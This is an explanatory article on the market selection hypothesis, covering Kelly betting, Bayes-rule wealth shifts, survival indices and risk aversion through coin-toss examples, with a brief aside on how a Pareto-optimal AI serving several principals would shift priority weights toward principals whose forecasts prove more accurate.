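# The market selection hypothesis: whether traders with inaccurate beliefs lose their wealth, and what this predicts for an AI serving several principals

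## What is the market selection hypothesis?

The market selection hypothesis is the claim in economics and finance that markets shift wealth toward traders with more accurate beliefs until the others have too little to affect prices much. Two people who disagree about the future can usually find a bet they both like, and over many such bets the better forecaster should come out ahead. Since rich traders move prices more than poor ones, prices should then drift toward what the better forecasters believe, even if nobody learns anything.

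Economists used the idea informally for decades before anyone checked it. Alvaro Sandroni (2000) and Lawrence Blume and David Easley (2006) proved versions of it for one important class of markets, but it fails in others.

### From firms to traders

The argument began with firms. Textbooks of the 1940s assumed that a firm maximises its profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected that this gives no guidance to a firm that cannot foresee the results of its choices. Each action has a range of possible profits, and these ranges overlap. If one action has a higher average profit and another has a narrower range, neither is "the maximum". Alchian proposed looking at results instead. Firms that make profits stay in business and firms that make losses disappear, whether the result came from reasoning or luck. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago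 on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has them can still predict where the traffic will be a day later.

Alchian argued that success depends on performance relative to competitors: "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf." The best method cannot win if nobody tries it. To show the role of luck, he borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off to match coins, and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is back to even. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A firm's long life is therefore poor evidence of skill unless we know how many firms started.

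Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, used the same mechanism to defend the assumption of profit maximisation, which Alchian had wanted to do without. He argued that businessmen act as if they had calculated their best course, just as an expert billiard player makes shots as if he had solved the equations of motion. A firm whose habits happen to agree with maximisation prospers and gains resources to expand, while a firm whose habits do not loses resources and can keep going only with money from outside. Friedman concluded that this "natural selection" helps to validate the assumption. *One analogy can hide another* (2009) relates that both evolutionary economists and mainstream defenders of maximisation now claim Alchian's article as their own.

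The claim about firms has not held up well. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), a survey of the later work, describes a model by Dutta and Radner in which firms that maximise the expected discounted value of their dividends eventually go bankrupt. These firms pay out so much that their reserves never exceed a certain level, and a long enough run of losses eventually exhausts them. Investors with mistaken expectations may also go on funding a badly run firm. Whether that firm survives depends on whether those investors keep their wealth, so the claim about firms depends partly on what happens to traders with inaccurate beliefs.

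Friedman also made the argument about traders in another 1953 essay, "The Case for Flexible Exchange Rates". Tavlas (2023), in *The Case for Flexible Exchange Rates in 1953 and 1969*, counts it among the most influential articles on exchange-rate systems from the Bretton Woods years. Critics feared that speculators would make floating currencies unstable. Friedman replied that speculators can do this in general only if, on average, they sell when a currency is cheap and buy when it is expensive, which means they lose money. By the selection argument, speculators who keep losing money eventually stop trading.

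Hart and Kreps (1986), in *Price Destabilizing Speculation*, quote this passage and dispute it. They point out that speculators buy when a price is likely to rise, which need not be when it is low. In their example, a crop normally sells for $10, but in one period out of a hundred demand pushes the price to $1,000. A warning sign precedes every such spike, but nine times out of ten it is a false alarm. Speculators who see the sign store up to 50 units, of which three in five survive storage. This is a good gamble, since $10 buys a one-in-ten chance of selling 0.6 of a unit at $1,000. But after most false alarms they sell off their stocks and the price falls to $9, a level it would never have reached without them. The example contradicts Friedman's claim that speculators who destabilise a price lose money, but it doesn't show that bad forecasters survive, because everyone in it forecasts correctly.

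Fama (1965), in *The Behavior of Stock-Market Prices*, made a similar argument about the stock market. He was defending the view that a share's past prices don't help predict its next move, so he had to account for mistakes that spread. One person who overrates a share attracts others, and the price rises above what the company's prospects warrant. Fama argued that sophisticated traders would notice the gap, expect it to close and sell, and that enough of them would burst the bubble early or prevent it. He thought their resources mattered more than their number, and that one well-informed, wealthy specialist in each security might be enough.

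That does not explain why well-informed traders should also be wealthy. Paul Cootner had given the reason a year earlier, in a passage that Blume and Easley quote. He argued that a group that forecasts better than average accumulates wealth, so its forecasts have more influence on the price, which moves closer to the true value.

### Why economists wanted it to be true

If the hypothesis holds, an economist may treat market prices as if people with correct beliefs had set them. Without some restriction on beliefs, economists would have almost no theory of prices. Blume and Easley note that if investors merely maximise expected utility according to whatever beliefs they hold, any pattern of prices is possible. If a ticket that pays £1 when a fair coin lands heads costs 95p, for example, the theory can explain the price by supposing that traders think heads very likely. Economists might justify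 assuming correct beliefs by arguing that errors cancel out across the market, or that people learn from experience. Selection assumes the least about individuals, since it needs only that somebody in the market is right and that being right is profitable.

The market selection hypothesis claims both that traders with inaccurate beliefs lose their wealth and that prices become accurate, but either can hold without the other. In *Market selection in large economies*, Massari (2019) cites models in which inaccurate traders lose everything but still distort prices forever. He also builds a model with infinitely many types of trader, in which the accurate traders lose everything and prices still become accurate.

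### The terms, with one coin

Take a coin that lands heads with a true chance of 0.7. Someone tosses it once each period, and each result, heads or tails, is a *state*. A trader's *beliefs* are the probabilities that the trader gives to the states. Ann puts heads at 0.6 and Ben puts it at 0.9, and neither ever changes their mind. (In more general models beliefs cover whole histories of states, so a trader can revise the forecast as the tosses come in.)

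An *Arrow security* is an asset that pays one unit if a specified state occurs and nothing otherwise, such as a ticket that pays £1 on heads. At 75p, Ben thinks this ticket is cheap and Ann thinks it is expensive, so they trade. In a *complete market*, people can trade on every difference of opinion about future states. Tickets on heads and on tails for every toss make the coin market complete. If the only asset were a bond that pays £1 however the coin lands, Ann and Ben could not bet on their disagreement. A trader's *wealth share* is the fraction of all wealth that the trader holds, so £30 out of £100 is a share of 0.3.

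How boldly a trader bets depends on *relative risk aversion*, written γ, which measures how fast the value of extra wealth falls as wealth grows. The usual formula for the utility of consuming an amount c is

u(c) = (c^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0 utility is linear, and a pound is worth the same to a rich trader as to a poor one. As γ approaches 1, the formula becomes the natural logarithm of c. With this *log utility*, going from £10 to £20 is worth as much as going from £100 to £200. A trader with γ = 0 would accept a fair-coin gamble that either doubles or halves their wealth, a trader with log utility would be indifferent, and a trader with γ = 2 would refuse.

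The *discount factor*, β, measures a trader's patience as the weight they put on next period's utility relative to this period's. Utility ten periods away counts for about 60% as much as utility today if β is 0.95, and about 90% as much if β is 0.99. Each trader in Massari's model, like most in this literature, chooses the consumption plan with the highest expected sum of discounted utilities, calculated from their own beliefs.

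*Pareto optimality* is subjective in the same way. An allocation is Pareto-optimal if no change could make one party better off, by that party's own beliefs and utility, without making another worse off. Suppose Ann and Ben both have log utility and each will have £50 whichever way the coin lands. This allocation is not Pareto-optimal, even though it looks fair and safe. Ben would gladly promise Ann £3 on tails in return for £1 on heads, and Ann would gladly accept, because each expects to gain. They cannot both be right, but Pareto optimality does not require accurate beliefs, so an allocation can be Pareto-optimal even if Ben keeps betting on a bad forecast indefinitely.

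### Measuring a bad forecast

To rank traders by accuracy one needs a measure of error, and the one that suits this subject is *relative entropy*: the average log-probability that a forecast p loses against the true distribution q. The formula is

I_q(p) = Σ q_s ln(q_s / p_s),

where the sum runs over the states s. It is zero only when p = q. For the coin, with q = 0.7 on heads:

Ann (0.6): 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ 0.108 − 0.086 = 0.022

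Ben (0.9): 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ −0.176 + 0.330 = 0.154

The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. Ben's probability is off by twice as much as Ann's, but his score is about seven times worse, mostly because he expects tails one time in ten and it comes up three times in ten. A trader who assigned tails zero probability would have an infinite score.

These losses are small per toss, but they accumulate. Over 100 tosses with exactly 70 heads, Ann's beliefs give the sequence that occurred about a ninth of its true probability, while Ben's give it about one five-millionth. Massari defines one trader as more accurate than another if the probability the first gave to the actual history, divided by the probability the second gave it, grows without limit with true probability one. When the tosses are independent and beliefs are fixed, a lower relative entropy guarantees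 this. The ratio can also distinguish between traders whose average losses per toss are the same in the long run, which matters once traders learn.

### What it means to survive

A trader *vanishes* if their share of wealth or consumption tends to zero. They can vanish without ever going bankrupt, since a share that halves every year never reaches zero.

Authors define survival in two ways. In the weaker sense, a trader *survives* if their share of wealth does not tend to zero. Massari applies this version to the consumption of a group of traders, and adds that a group dominates if the other group vanishes. In the stronger sense, a trader survives only if their share stays above some positive floor forever. For example, suppose two traders bet on a fair coin. One believes the probability of heads is 0.4, the other believes it is 0.6, and each divides their wealth between the heads and tails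 tickets in proportion to their beliefs. Because they are equally wrong, the lead passes back and forth between them forever, and each trader holds nearly everything at some times and nearly nothing at others. Both survive in the weaker sense but not in the stronger, so some results about survival depend on the definition.

The same arithmetic can apply to influence over an AI that serves several principals, meaning the people, companies or states on whose behalf it makes decisions. Suppose these principals disagree about the facts as well as about what they want. The AI could give each principal a priority weight, the number by which it multiplies that principal's expected utility when it chooses an action. Critch, Desai and Russell proved that a Pareto-optimal policy cannot in general keep these weights fixed. Each weight rises or falls with the probability that its principal had given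 to what then happened, as a trader's wealth does. A principal with Ben's forecasts would lose influence over the AI just as Ben loses money to Ann.

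## Why does betting in proportion to one's beliefs shift wealth by Bayes' rule?

How quickly Ben loses money to Ann depends on how much each of them stakes. The arithmetic is simplest when both follow a rule from *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956), because wealth then moves between traders exactly as Bayes' rule moves probability between hypotheses.

### Kelly's gambler

Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, was writing about information theory, not markets. Claude Shannon had defined the rate at which a noisy channel transmits information, but that rate had a practical meaning only for people who encoded their messages suitably. Kelly used gambling to give it a meaning that didn't depend on coding. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games while bets are still open. If the wire is perfect, the gambler stakes everything each time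 and doubles his money with every game. If the wire is sometimes wrong, staking everything still gives the highest expected wealth, but the first wrong tip ruins him. Suppose the tips are right 70% of the time and bets pay even money. If he starts with £1 and stakes everything each time, his expected wealth after 20 bets is about £837. He has about a 1-in-1,250 chance of holding over a million pounds, and otherwise he has nothing.

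Now let the gambler stake a fixed fraction f of his wealth each time. A win multiplies his wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After N bets with W wins and L losses, he has (1 + f)^W (1 − f)^L times what he started with. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and by the law of large numbers the share of wins settles at the true chance of winning, q. His log wealth therefore grows per bet at the rate

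G = q ln(1 + f) + (1 − q) ln(1 − f).

The rate is highest at f = 2q − 1. With q = 0.7, this means staking 40% of his wealth on each bet, and the gambler's wealth then grows by about 8.6% a bet in the long run. If he stakes 80%, G is negative and he eventually loses almost everything, even though every bet is in his favour. The maximum of G, measured in base-2 logarithms, equals Shannon's rate of transmission for the wire.

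Kelly proved that this gambler eventually overtakes, and stays ahead of, anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction. He left open whether a strategy that changes with time or past results could do better. Breiman (1961), in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, showed that it could not, by two standards. As the target fortune grows, no strategy reaches it in a shorter expected time than the one that maximises expected log wealth. The ratio of any other strategy's wealth to that strategy's wealth also never grows without limit, and it shrinks to zero if the other strategy's shortfalls in expected log growth add up to infinity.

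*Optimal strategies for repeated games* extends the results to a wider class of gambles. It also shows that after any finite number of bets, any other strategy's fortune divided by the Kelly bettor's has an expected value of at most one. A rival therefore has at most a one-in-ten chance of finishing with ten times the Kelly bettor's wealth. All of these results assume that the Kelly bettor knows the true chances.

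### Betting one's beliefs

In a complete market a trader can divide money among Arrow securities for every state. Suppose a trader puts a share a_s of their wealth into tickets on state s, at a price of π_s each. If s occurs, their wealth is multiplied by a_s/π_s. A trader with beliefs p therefore expects log wealth to change by

Σ p_s ln(a_s/π_s) = Σ p_s ln a_s − Σ p_s ln π_s.

Only the sum containing a_s depends on the trader's choices. It falls short of its maximum by I_p(a), the relative entropy of the stakes against the trader's beliefs, which is zero only when a = p. So the trader maximizes the sum by staking 60% of their wealth on a state they think 60% likely, whatever the ticket costs. As Kelly put it, the gambler "ignores the posted odds in placing his bets". Breiman states the same result for any set of bets of which exactly one can win.

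If Ann bets in proportion to her beliefs, she can spend most of her money on heads tickets she thinks are overpriced and still have a net bet against heads. Suppose she has £50 and believes heads has a chance of 0.6, while heads tickets sell at 75p and tails tickets at 25p. She spends £30 on heads, which buys 40 tickets, and £20 on tails, which buys 80. She will have £40 if the coin lands heads and £80 if it lands tails, the same as if she had kept £40 and bet £10 on tails at three to one. Her heads tickets offset half of her tails tickets, and the other half are her net bet. The price affects the size of this net bet, because the same £30 buys fewer tickets when they cost more.

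A gambler can bet in proportion to their beliefs and ignore the odds only if a full set of tickets, one on each horse, costs exactly what it pays out. If the racetrack takes a cut, bets that cancel each other out lose money, so the gambler should hold some cash back and take the odds into account.

### From bets to Bayes' rule

Suppose every trader bets this way, takes prices as given and infers nothing from them about what other people know. Scale total wealth to one and let w_i be trader i's share. In every state the tickets have to pay out all the wealth there is, so there must be one ticket for each state, which traders can own in fractions. Trader i spends w_i p_i(s) on state s. The price of the ticket is all the money that traders spend on it:

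π(s) = Σ_i w_i p_i(s).

The price of a state is thus the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by their wealth. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) derive this price for a market on a yes-or-no event and credit Rubinstein with an earlier version from the 1970s.

Trader i's money buys a fraction w_i p_i(s)/π(s) of the ticket. If s occurs, the ticket pays one, so that fraction is the trader's new wealth:

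w_i′ = w_i p_i(s) / π(s).

A statistician who doesn't know which trader has the right model of the coin could give trader i's model a prior probability of w_i. When s occurs, she multiplies each prior by the probability that model gave to s, then divides by the total probability of s, Σ_i w_i p_i(s). This is Bayes' rule, and it matches the formula for wealth term by term, with wealth as the prior and the price as the statistician's forecast. The traders don't have to be Bayesians. Ann and Ben never revise their beliefs, yet the price changes as if someone were weighing their track records. A trader who stakes nothing on a state loses everything the first time it occurs and can't recover, just as a model whose probability falls to zero under Bayes' rule stays at zero.

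Beuoy (2026), in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, uses this equivalence to score forecasts that change over time. He has forecasting models bet against each other by Kelly's rule, and treats each model's bankroll as the probability that it is the correct one. In his basketball example, one modeller puts the home team's chance of winning at 80%, 50%, 50% and 80% at the start of the four quarters, and a second puts it at 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%. The home team wins, and the usual average scores rate the two equally. But if each starts with $50 and they bet against each other, the first finishes with about $40.55, because both times they disagree, he bets against the second modeller's number and later adopts it. They agree by the start of the last quarter, so their bets are effectively settled and the result of the game doesn't change either bankroll.

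To compare two traders one doesn't need prices at all. Both divide by the same price, so it cancels:

w_A′/w_B′ = (w_A/w_B) × p_A(s)/p_B(s).

Each round therefore adds ln(p_A(s)/p_B(s)) to the logarithm of the wealth ratio. On average, under the true probabilities q, it adds

Σ q_s ln(p_A(s)/p_B(s)) = I_q(p_B) − I_q(p_A).

Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) apply the law of large numbers to this sum in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*. If states are independent draws and traders keep fixed investment rules, the log ratio per round converges to the difference in relative entropies, and a trader whose relative entropy is lower than everyone else's ends up with all the wealth. Relative entropy is therefore the right measure of how bad a forecast is here.

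### Ann against Ben

Ann puts heads at 0.6, Ben puts it at 0.9 and the true chance is 0.7. Each starts with half the wealth.

| | Ann's share | Ben's share | Price of the next heads ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| After heads | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| After tails | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| After one of each, in either order | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Every head multiplies Ann's wealth relative to Ben's by two-thirds, and every tail multiplies it by four. Heads are more common, but Ann gains enough from each tail that the log of this ratio rises by an average of 0.154 − 0.022 = 0.132 nats a round.

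Luck can hide this drift for many rounds. In a single round the log ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.82, several times the drift. After 50 rounds its mean is about 6.6, which corresponds to Ann holding over 700 times as much as Ben, but its standard deviation is about 5.8. Ben is ahead whenever more than about 77% of the tosses have landed heads, which has roughly a one in seven chance of happening after 50 rounds and about a 1% chance after 200. The mean grows in proportion to the number of rounds and the standard deviation only with its square root, so Ann's average lead eventually becomes much larger than the variation due to luck.

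Ann is wrong too, but she wins because she is less wrong than Ben, much as Alchian's firms only had to be faster than their competitors. Suppose a third trader, who correctly put the probability of heads at 0.7, joined with a millionth of Ann's wealth. The drift in the new trader's favour would be only 0.022 nats a round, but she would draw level with Ann after about 640 rounds on average.

Ben loses his wealth partly because he bets too much. Once Ann holds nearly everything, a heads ticket costs about 60p and pays 70p on average, so Ben's expected profit is 12.5% a toss. But his wealth rises by half with each head and falls by three-quarters with each tail, and since nearly a third of tosses land tails, it still shrinks towards zero in the long run. His expected profit stays positive because a long enough run of heads would make him very rich, though such a run hardly ever happens.

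For a trader too small to move the price, log wealth grows at the rate I_q(π) − I_q(p), so the trader gains only by being more accurate than the price, as measured by relative entropy. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, give an example in which a forecaster beats the market by a different measure but still loses money. Three outcomes have true chances of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. The market prices are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, and the forecaster's probabilities are 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. The forecaster's squared errors add up to less than the market's (0.92 against 0.98), yet Kelly betting loses 28% of the money on average. Gu and colleagues attribute the loss to Kelly's assumption that the forecast is the truth. It can also be explained by the forecaster's higher relative entropy (2.09 against 1.46 for the price), which is the measure that matters to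 a Kelly bettor. The forecaster gave the most likely outcome a probability of only 0.04. For other measures of accuracy, Gu and colleagues construct other betting rules, each with a positive expected profit whenever the forecaster beats the price by that measure and the market is liquid enough.

### How the price compares with the best trader

So far the argument has assumed that the coin has a true chance of landing heads. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove a result that needs no such assumption. They measure a forecaster's *log loss*, which is the sum over all rounds of ln(1/probability given to what happened). Let L be the log loss of the market price and L_i that of trader i, who starts with a share w_i. Then, for every trader,

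L ≤ L_i + ln(1/w_i).

Multiplying the wealth updates together shows that trader i's final share is w_i e^(L − L_i). No share can exceed one, so ln w_i + L − L_i ≤ 0.

The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one an adversary chose to make the market's forecasts do badly. If 100 traders start with equal wealth, the price's total log loss exceeds the best trader's by at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, however many rounds they play. The proof also shows that the price's log loss exceeds a trader's by exactly the logarithm of the factor by which that trader's share of wealth has grown, so traders can get richer in this market only by forecasting better than the price.

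This does not guarantee accurate prices, because the market is measured against the best trader present rather than the true probabilities. In Ann and Ben's market, the true chance of heads is 0.7. The price of heads starts at 0.75 and tends to 0.6 as Ann's share of the wealth approaches one, so it ends up further from the true chance than it started.

With more traders, somebody is likely to be close to the truth. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors with equal wealth and fixed beliefs drawn at random between 0 and 1, who bet for 150 rounds on an event with a true chance of 0.5. The price stayed very close to the proportion of past rounds in which the event had occurred. In one run, the event occurred in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and wealth was then highest among traders whose belief was near two-thirds. The distribution of wealth across all the traders matched the beliefs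 of a Bayesian who at first considered every chance equally likely and then saw the same 15 rounds. The researchers also found that when only some of the traders are Kelly bettors, wealth still shifts among those bettors by Bayes' rule.

### Samuelson's objection

Kelly limited his case for betting this way to gamblers who reinvest their winnings over many bets. He said that he used the logarithm because it adds up over repeated bets, not because of how the gambler values money. If the game stopped after a fixed number of bets, he conceded, the right stake would depend on how the gambler compares being broke with having a fortune. He also gave the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, who should put the dollar on whichever bet has the highest expected return.

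Many later writers were less careful, and the economist Paul Samuelson spent decades correcting them. In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted 2011), he granted that a trader who follows the log rule is virtually certain to end up richer than one who follows another rule, but he denied that this makes the log rule best for everybody. For any trader with constant relative risk aversion other than γ = 1, the log rule is suboptimal at every horizon, and it does not become a good approximation as the horizon grows.

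An example that Samuelson put to William Ziemba, a defender of Kelly betting, shows how the strategy can leave an investor worse off by their own preferences. In each period a share turns £1 into either £4 or 25p with equal chances, while cash earns nothing. An investor with log utility keeps half their wealth in the share. Harriet, who has γ = 2, keeps two-ninths in it, and she values this plan as much as a certain return of 11% a period. If she kept half in the share instead, she would value that plan no more than holding only cash. The gap grows with the number of periods, and over 20 periods her own plan is worth about eight times as much to her as the log investor's.

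Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, accepts the mathematics but argues that Kelly betting is still useful. He cites a reply by Harry Markowitz, who thought it fair to say that one portfolio does better "in the long run" than another if it is certain to overtake it eventually and stay ahead forever. Markowitz added that the log rule is asymptotically optimal for an investor who cares about their growth rate rather than their final wealth. That seems right, but such an investor is unusual, since most people presumably care about what they can buy.

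Ziemba also reports simulations in which an investor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14%. Kelly betting multiplied the money more than a hundredfold in 166 of 1,000 trials, but left only $18 in the worst trial. Betting half the Kelly amount produced a gain that large in only one trial, but left $145 in the worst. Many practitioners bet only a fraction of the Kelly amount, which has the same effect as moving one's beliefs toward the market price.

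More recent work has narrowed the gap between the two sides. In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026; Larry Samuelson, not Paul) show that over a long horizon an investor with constant relative risk aversion holds the Kelly portfolio for a distorted set of probabilities. The distortion is optimistic for moderately risk-averse investors and pessimistic for more risk-averse ones. Harriet's two-ninths, for instance, is what a log investor would choose if he thought the good outcome had a chance of one-third instead of a half. Harriet's expected utility still depends mostly on the rare histories that the law of large numbers lets a Kelly bettor ignore, because she minds them so much. *Betting Around the Clock* (2026) calls the claim that the log rule is best in the long run "both true and ambiguous", and finds that when market time runs at an uncertain pace,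 attitudes to that uncertainty matter even over an infinite horizon.

The dispute is about what people should want and doesn't affect the account of how wealth moves. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, reprinted 2011), Samuelson opens by conceding that the log bettor will beat him "with odds that go to one". The account can also hold when traders spend some of their wealth. Easley and colleagues point out that a trader who maximises the discounted sum of log utility from consumption also bets in proportion to their beliefs. Such a trader invests a fraction β of their wealth each period, where β is their discount factor, and consumes the rest. If all traders have the same β, their shares of wealth move exactly as Ann's and Ben's do.

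## Why do beliefs decide survival in a complete market, and not risk attitudes?

When traders bet their wealth in proportion to their beliefs, their shares of wealth change according to Bayes' rule. Samuelson objected that most people have no reason to bet this way. An accurate trader who bets too boldly might then lose to a less accurate one who bets more sensibly. If so, survival would depend on a trader's attitude to risk as well as the accuracy of their beliefs.

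Risk attitudes can decide survival when all traders have to save at the same rate. Blume and Easley (1992) showed that, among traders who share a savings rule, those who maximise the expected logarithm of next period's wealth end up with all the wealth. If nobody bets that way, the winners need not be the best forecasters. Sandroni's (2000) *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* starts from this result but lets traders choose their own saving, and finds that among equally patient traders the accurate ones prosper most.

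### What changes when traders choose their saving

Suppose Carl knows that the true chance of heads is 0.7 and has γ = 1/3, so he bets more boldly than a log trader. Nearly all the wealth belongs to Lena, who has log utility and puts heads at 0.65, so a heads ticket costs 65% as much as a full set of tickets. Both have a discount factor of 0.95. At these prices, Carl's best plan is to stake about 79% of his savings on heads and 21% on tails, while Lena stakes 65% and 35%. The relative entropy between the true chances and his stakes is 0.020, compared with 0.006 for hers. If both must save 95% of their wealth each period, Carl's share of the wealth shrinks by about 1.5% a toss in the long run, even though his forecast is correct.

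If Carl can choose how much to save, he saves about 98%, because heads tickets look like a bargain to him and he doesn't much mind the risk. Lena, as a log trader, still saves 95%. The extra saving adds about 3.2% a toss to Carl's wealth relative to Lena's, which is more than he loses by overbetting, so his share now grows by about 1.7% a toss while it is small. An equally accurate trader with γ = 2 would bet more cautiously than Carl and save slightly less than Lena, but that trader's share would also grow, by about 0.3% a toss.

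Carl's case is no accident of the numbers. Sandroni proved his result for an economy of "Lucas trees", a standard model in which all consumption comes from assets that yield dividends as trees yield fruit. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended it to any Pareto-optimal allocation, and showed that discount factors and beliefs alone determine whether each consumer vanishes or survives. Their argument needs four main assumptions:

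- Markets are complete.
- The total endowment, meaning everything there is to consume in a period, always stays between two fixed positive numbers.
- A trader's marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption, falls as consumption rises and goes to infinity as consumption goes to zero.
- Each trader maximises the expected sum of discounted utilities.

The theory also assumes that the number of traders is finite and that none of them gives zero probability to something that can happen. Beliefs are otherwise unrestricted. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) point out that any rule for turning past states into a forecast of the next one is equivalent to some belief about whole histories. The theory therefore covers traders who revise their forecasts in foolish ways as well as those who never revise them.

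Trade in a complete market leads to a Pareto-optimal allocation, so whatever is true of all such allocations is true of the market's allocation. The proof relies on this and doesn't use prices, so its result also applies when a planner chooses a Pareto-optimal allocation without any market.

### Deriving the result

Every Pareto-optimal allocation maximises a weighted sum of the traders' expected utilities, for some fixed set of weights λ. Take a particular history h of t tosses. Ann's expected utility contains the term β_A^t p_A(h) u_A(c_A(h)), where p_A(h) is the probability she gives to that history and c_A(h) is what she will consume if it happens. A little more consumption for Ann in that history therefore raises the weighted sum at the rate λ_A β_A^t p_A(h) u_A′(c_A(h)), where u′ is marginal utility. If this rate were higher for Ann than for Ben, the planner could raise the sum by moving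 some consumption from Ben to Ann in that history. At the optimum the two rates must be equal:

λ_A β_A^t p_A(h) u_A′(c_A(h)) = λ_B β_B^t p_B(h) u_B′(c_B(h)).

Traders in a market behave as if someone had set the weights, though nobody does. Each trader's weight is one divided by their marginal utility in the first period, so a trader who starts out richer has a larger weight. With these weights, each side of the equation equals the price, at the start, of a unit of consumption in history h.

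Rearranging gives

u_B′(c_B(h)) / u_A′(c_A(h)) = (λ_A/λ_B) × (β_A/β_B)^t × p_A(h)/p_B(h).

Suppose Ann and Ben are equally patient, so the middle factor is one. Ann's forecasts are more accurate, so p_A(h)/p_B(h) grows without limit as the tosses accumulate, and the left-hand side must grow with it. Ann's marginal utility can't fall to zero, because she can't consume more than the total endowment, which has an upper bound. Ben's marginal utility must therefore go to infinity, which happens only if his consumption goes to zero.

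The only assumptions about the two utility functions are that marginal utility is positive at the upper bound and infinite only at zero. Ben would therefore vanish even if Ann were almost risk-neutral and he were extremely risk-averse, or the reverse.

Blume and Easley give a less formal explanation in their 2007 survey. Someone who is sure that a coin has a 0.6 chance of heads is also sure that 60% of an endless series of tosses will be heads. They would trade everything they own in histories with any other long-run proportion for more in the histories they think possible. If one trader has the right probability, everybody else has sold that trader their claims to the history that actually occurs. This explanation doesn't cover Ann and Ben, because the true chance is 0.7 and both have sold their claims to the history that occurs. The ratio of probabilities still ranks them, because Ann sold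 hers more slowly.

The proof depends on each assumption. If the total endowment grew forever, Ann's marginal utility could fall to zero, the equation could hold without Ben's consumption going to zero, and the shape of utility would matter again. If marginal utility at zero were finite, Ben could consume nothing while the ratio of probabilities was finite, and whether he did would depend on his utility function. Additive utility makes the value of consumption in one history independent of consumption in others, so the proof can treat each history separately. In an incomplete market, a single set of weights need not apply to every history.

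The equation also applies to Harriet, Samuelson's investor with γ = 2, if she shares a complete market with a log investor. If they have the same beliefs and discount factor, the right-hand side never changes, so neither vanishes. In Samuelson's dispute with the Kelly bettors, both investors faced favourable gambles at fixed prices and could grow rich without limit, so the log investor could get permanently ahead of Harriet. In a market where total consumption has an upper bound, he can do that only by forecasting better or being more patient.

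### When patience beats accuracy

If discount factors differ, (β_A/β_B)^t grows or shrinks exponentially, just as the ratio of probabilities does. For independent tosses and fixed beliefs, take the logarithm of the right-hand side and divide by t. By the law of large numbers the result tends to the difference between two numbers, one for each trader:

s_i = ln β_i − I_q(p_i).

Blume and Easley call this the *survival index* and prove that any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes. If the chances of the next state depend on the current one, as tomorrow's weather depends on today's, the same formula works with the relative entropy of the forecasts averaged across states, weighting each state by how often it occurs.

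The index puts patience and accuracy on one scale, so enough patience can make up for a worse forecast. Suppose again that the coin's true chance is 0.7. Clara has the right belief, and Dan is wrong but more patient.

| | Belief in heads | β | ln β | I_q(p) | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 0.70 | 0.95 | −0.0513 | 0 | −0.0513 |
| Dan | 0.61 | 0.97 | −0.0305 | 0.0176 | −0.0481 |

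Dan loses 0.018 a toss through his bad forecast but gains 0.021 through his patience, so Clara's share of the wealth shrinks toward zero. The price of a heads ticket then tends to 61% of the price of a full set, which is the wrong value, even though one of the traders knew the right one from the start.

Clara has not made a mistake, because no plan she can afford is better by her own beliefs and preferences. She sells claims on the distant future to someone who values them more, and she consumes more early on. If she and Dan both have log utility and start with equal wealth, she consumes 5% of her wealth each period and he consumes 3% of his, so at first she gets five-eighths of total consumption. Survival here measures only who consumes in the long run, so it doesn't show who has the better life.

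Dan's advantage is only 0.003 a toss, while luck moves the log ratio by about 0.18 on a typical toss, so the drift takes more than 3,000 tosses to match one standard deviation of the luck. If he put heads at 0.60 instead of 0.61, he would vanish instead. Patience can also offset only a limited amount of error. Since β must be below one, ln β is negative, and nobody whose relative entropy exceeds 0.051 can outlast Clara. Ben's is 0.154, so he would lose to her however patient he was.

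This is why Sandroni's result needs traders with equal discount factors. *The Wisdom of the Crowd in Dynamic Economies* (Dindo and Massari, 2019) lists a common discount factor as a separate assumption, which ensures that the market selects the most accurate traders rather than those who save the most. The usual form of the market selection hypothesis therefore covers only equally patient traders. That is a strong restriction, because there is no obvious reason why good forecasters should be at least as patient as everyone else.

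### Risk aversion sets the speed

Although risk attitudes don't affect who survives in these markets, they do affect how fast the others decline. Suppose both traders have the same constant relative risk aversion γ. Marginal utility is then c^(−γ), and substituting this into the optimality condition gives

c_A(h)/c_B(h) = [(λ_A/λ_B) × (β_A/β_B)^t × p_A(h)/p_B(h)]^(1/γ).

With γ = 1 and equal discount factors, this is Bayes' rule again. For other values of γ, the same ratio of weighted probabilities is raised to the power 1/γ. A ratio that grows without limit still does so when raised to a positive power, so γ affects only how fast Ben declines.

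Ann assigns a sequence of 100 tosses with exactly 70 heads about 540,000 times the probability that Ben does. If they are equally patient and have equal weights, their consumption after those tosses depends on γ as follows.

| γ | Ann's consumption as a multiple of Ben's | Ben's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 540,000 | 0.0002% |
| 2 | 740 | 0.14% |
| 4 | 27 | 3.6% |
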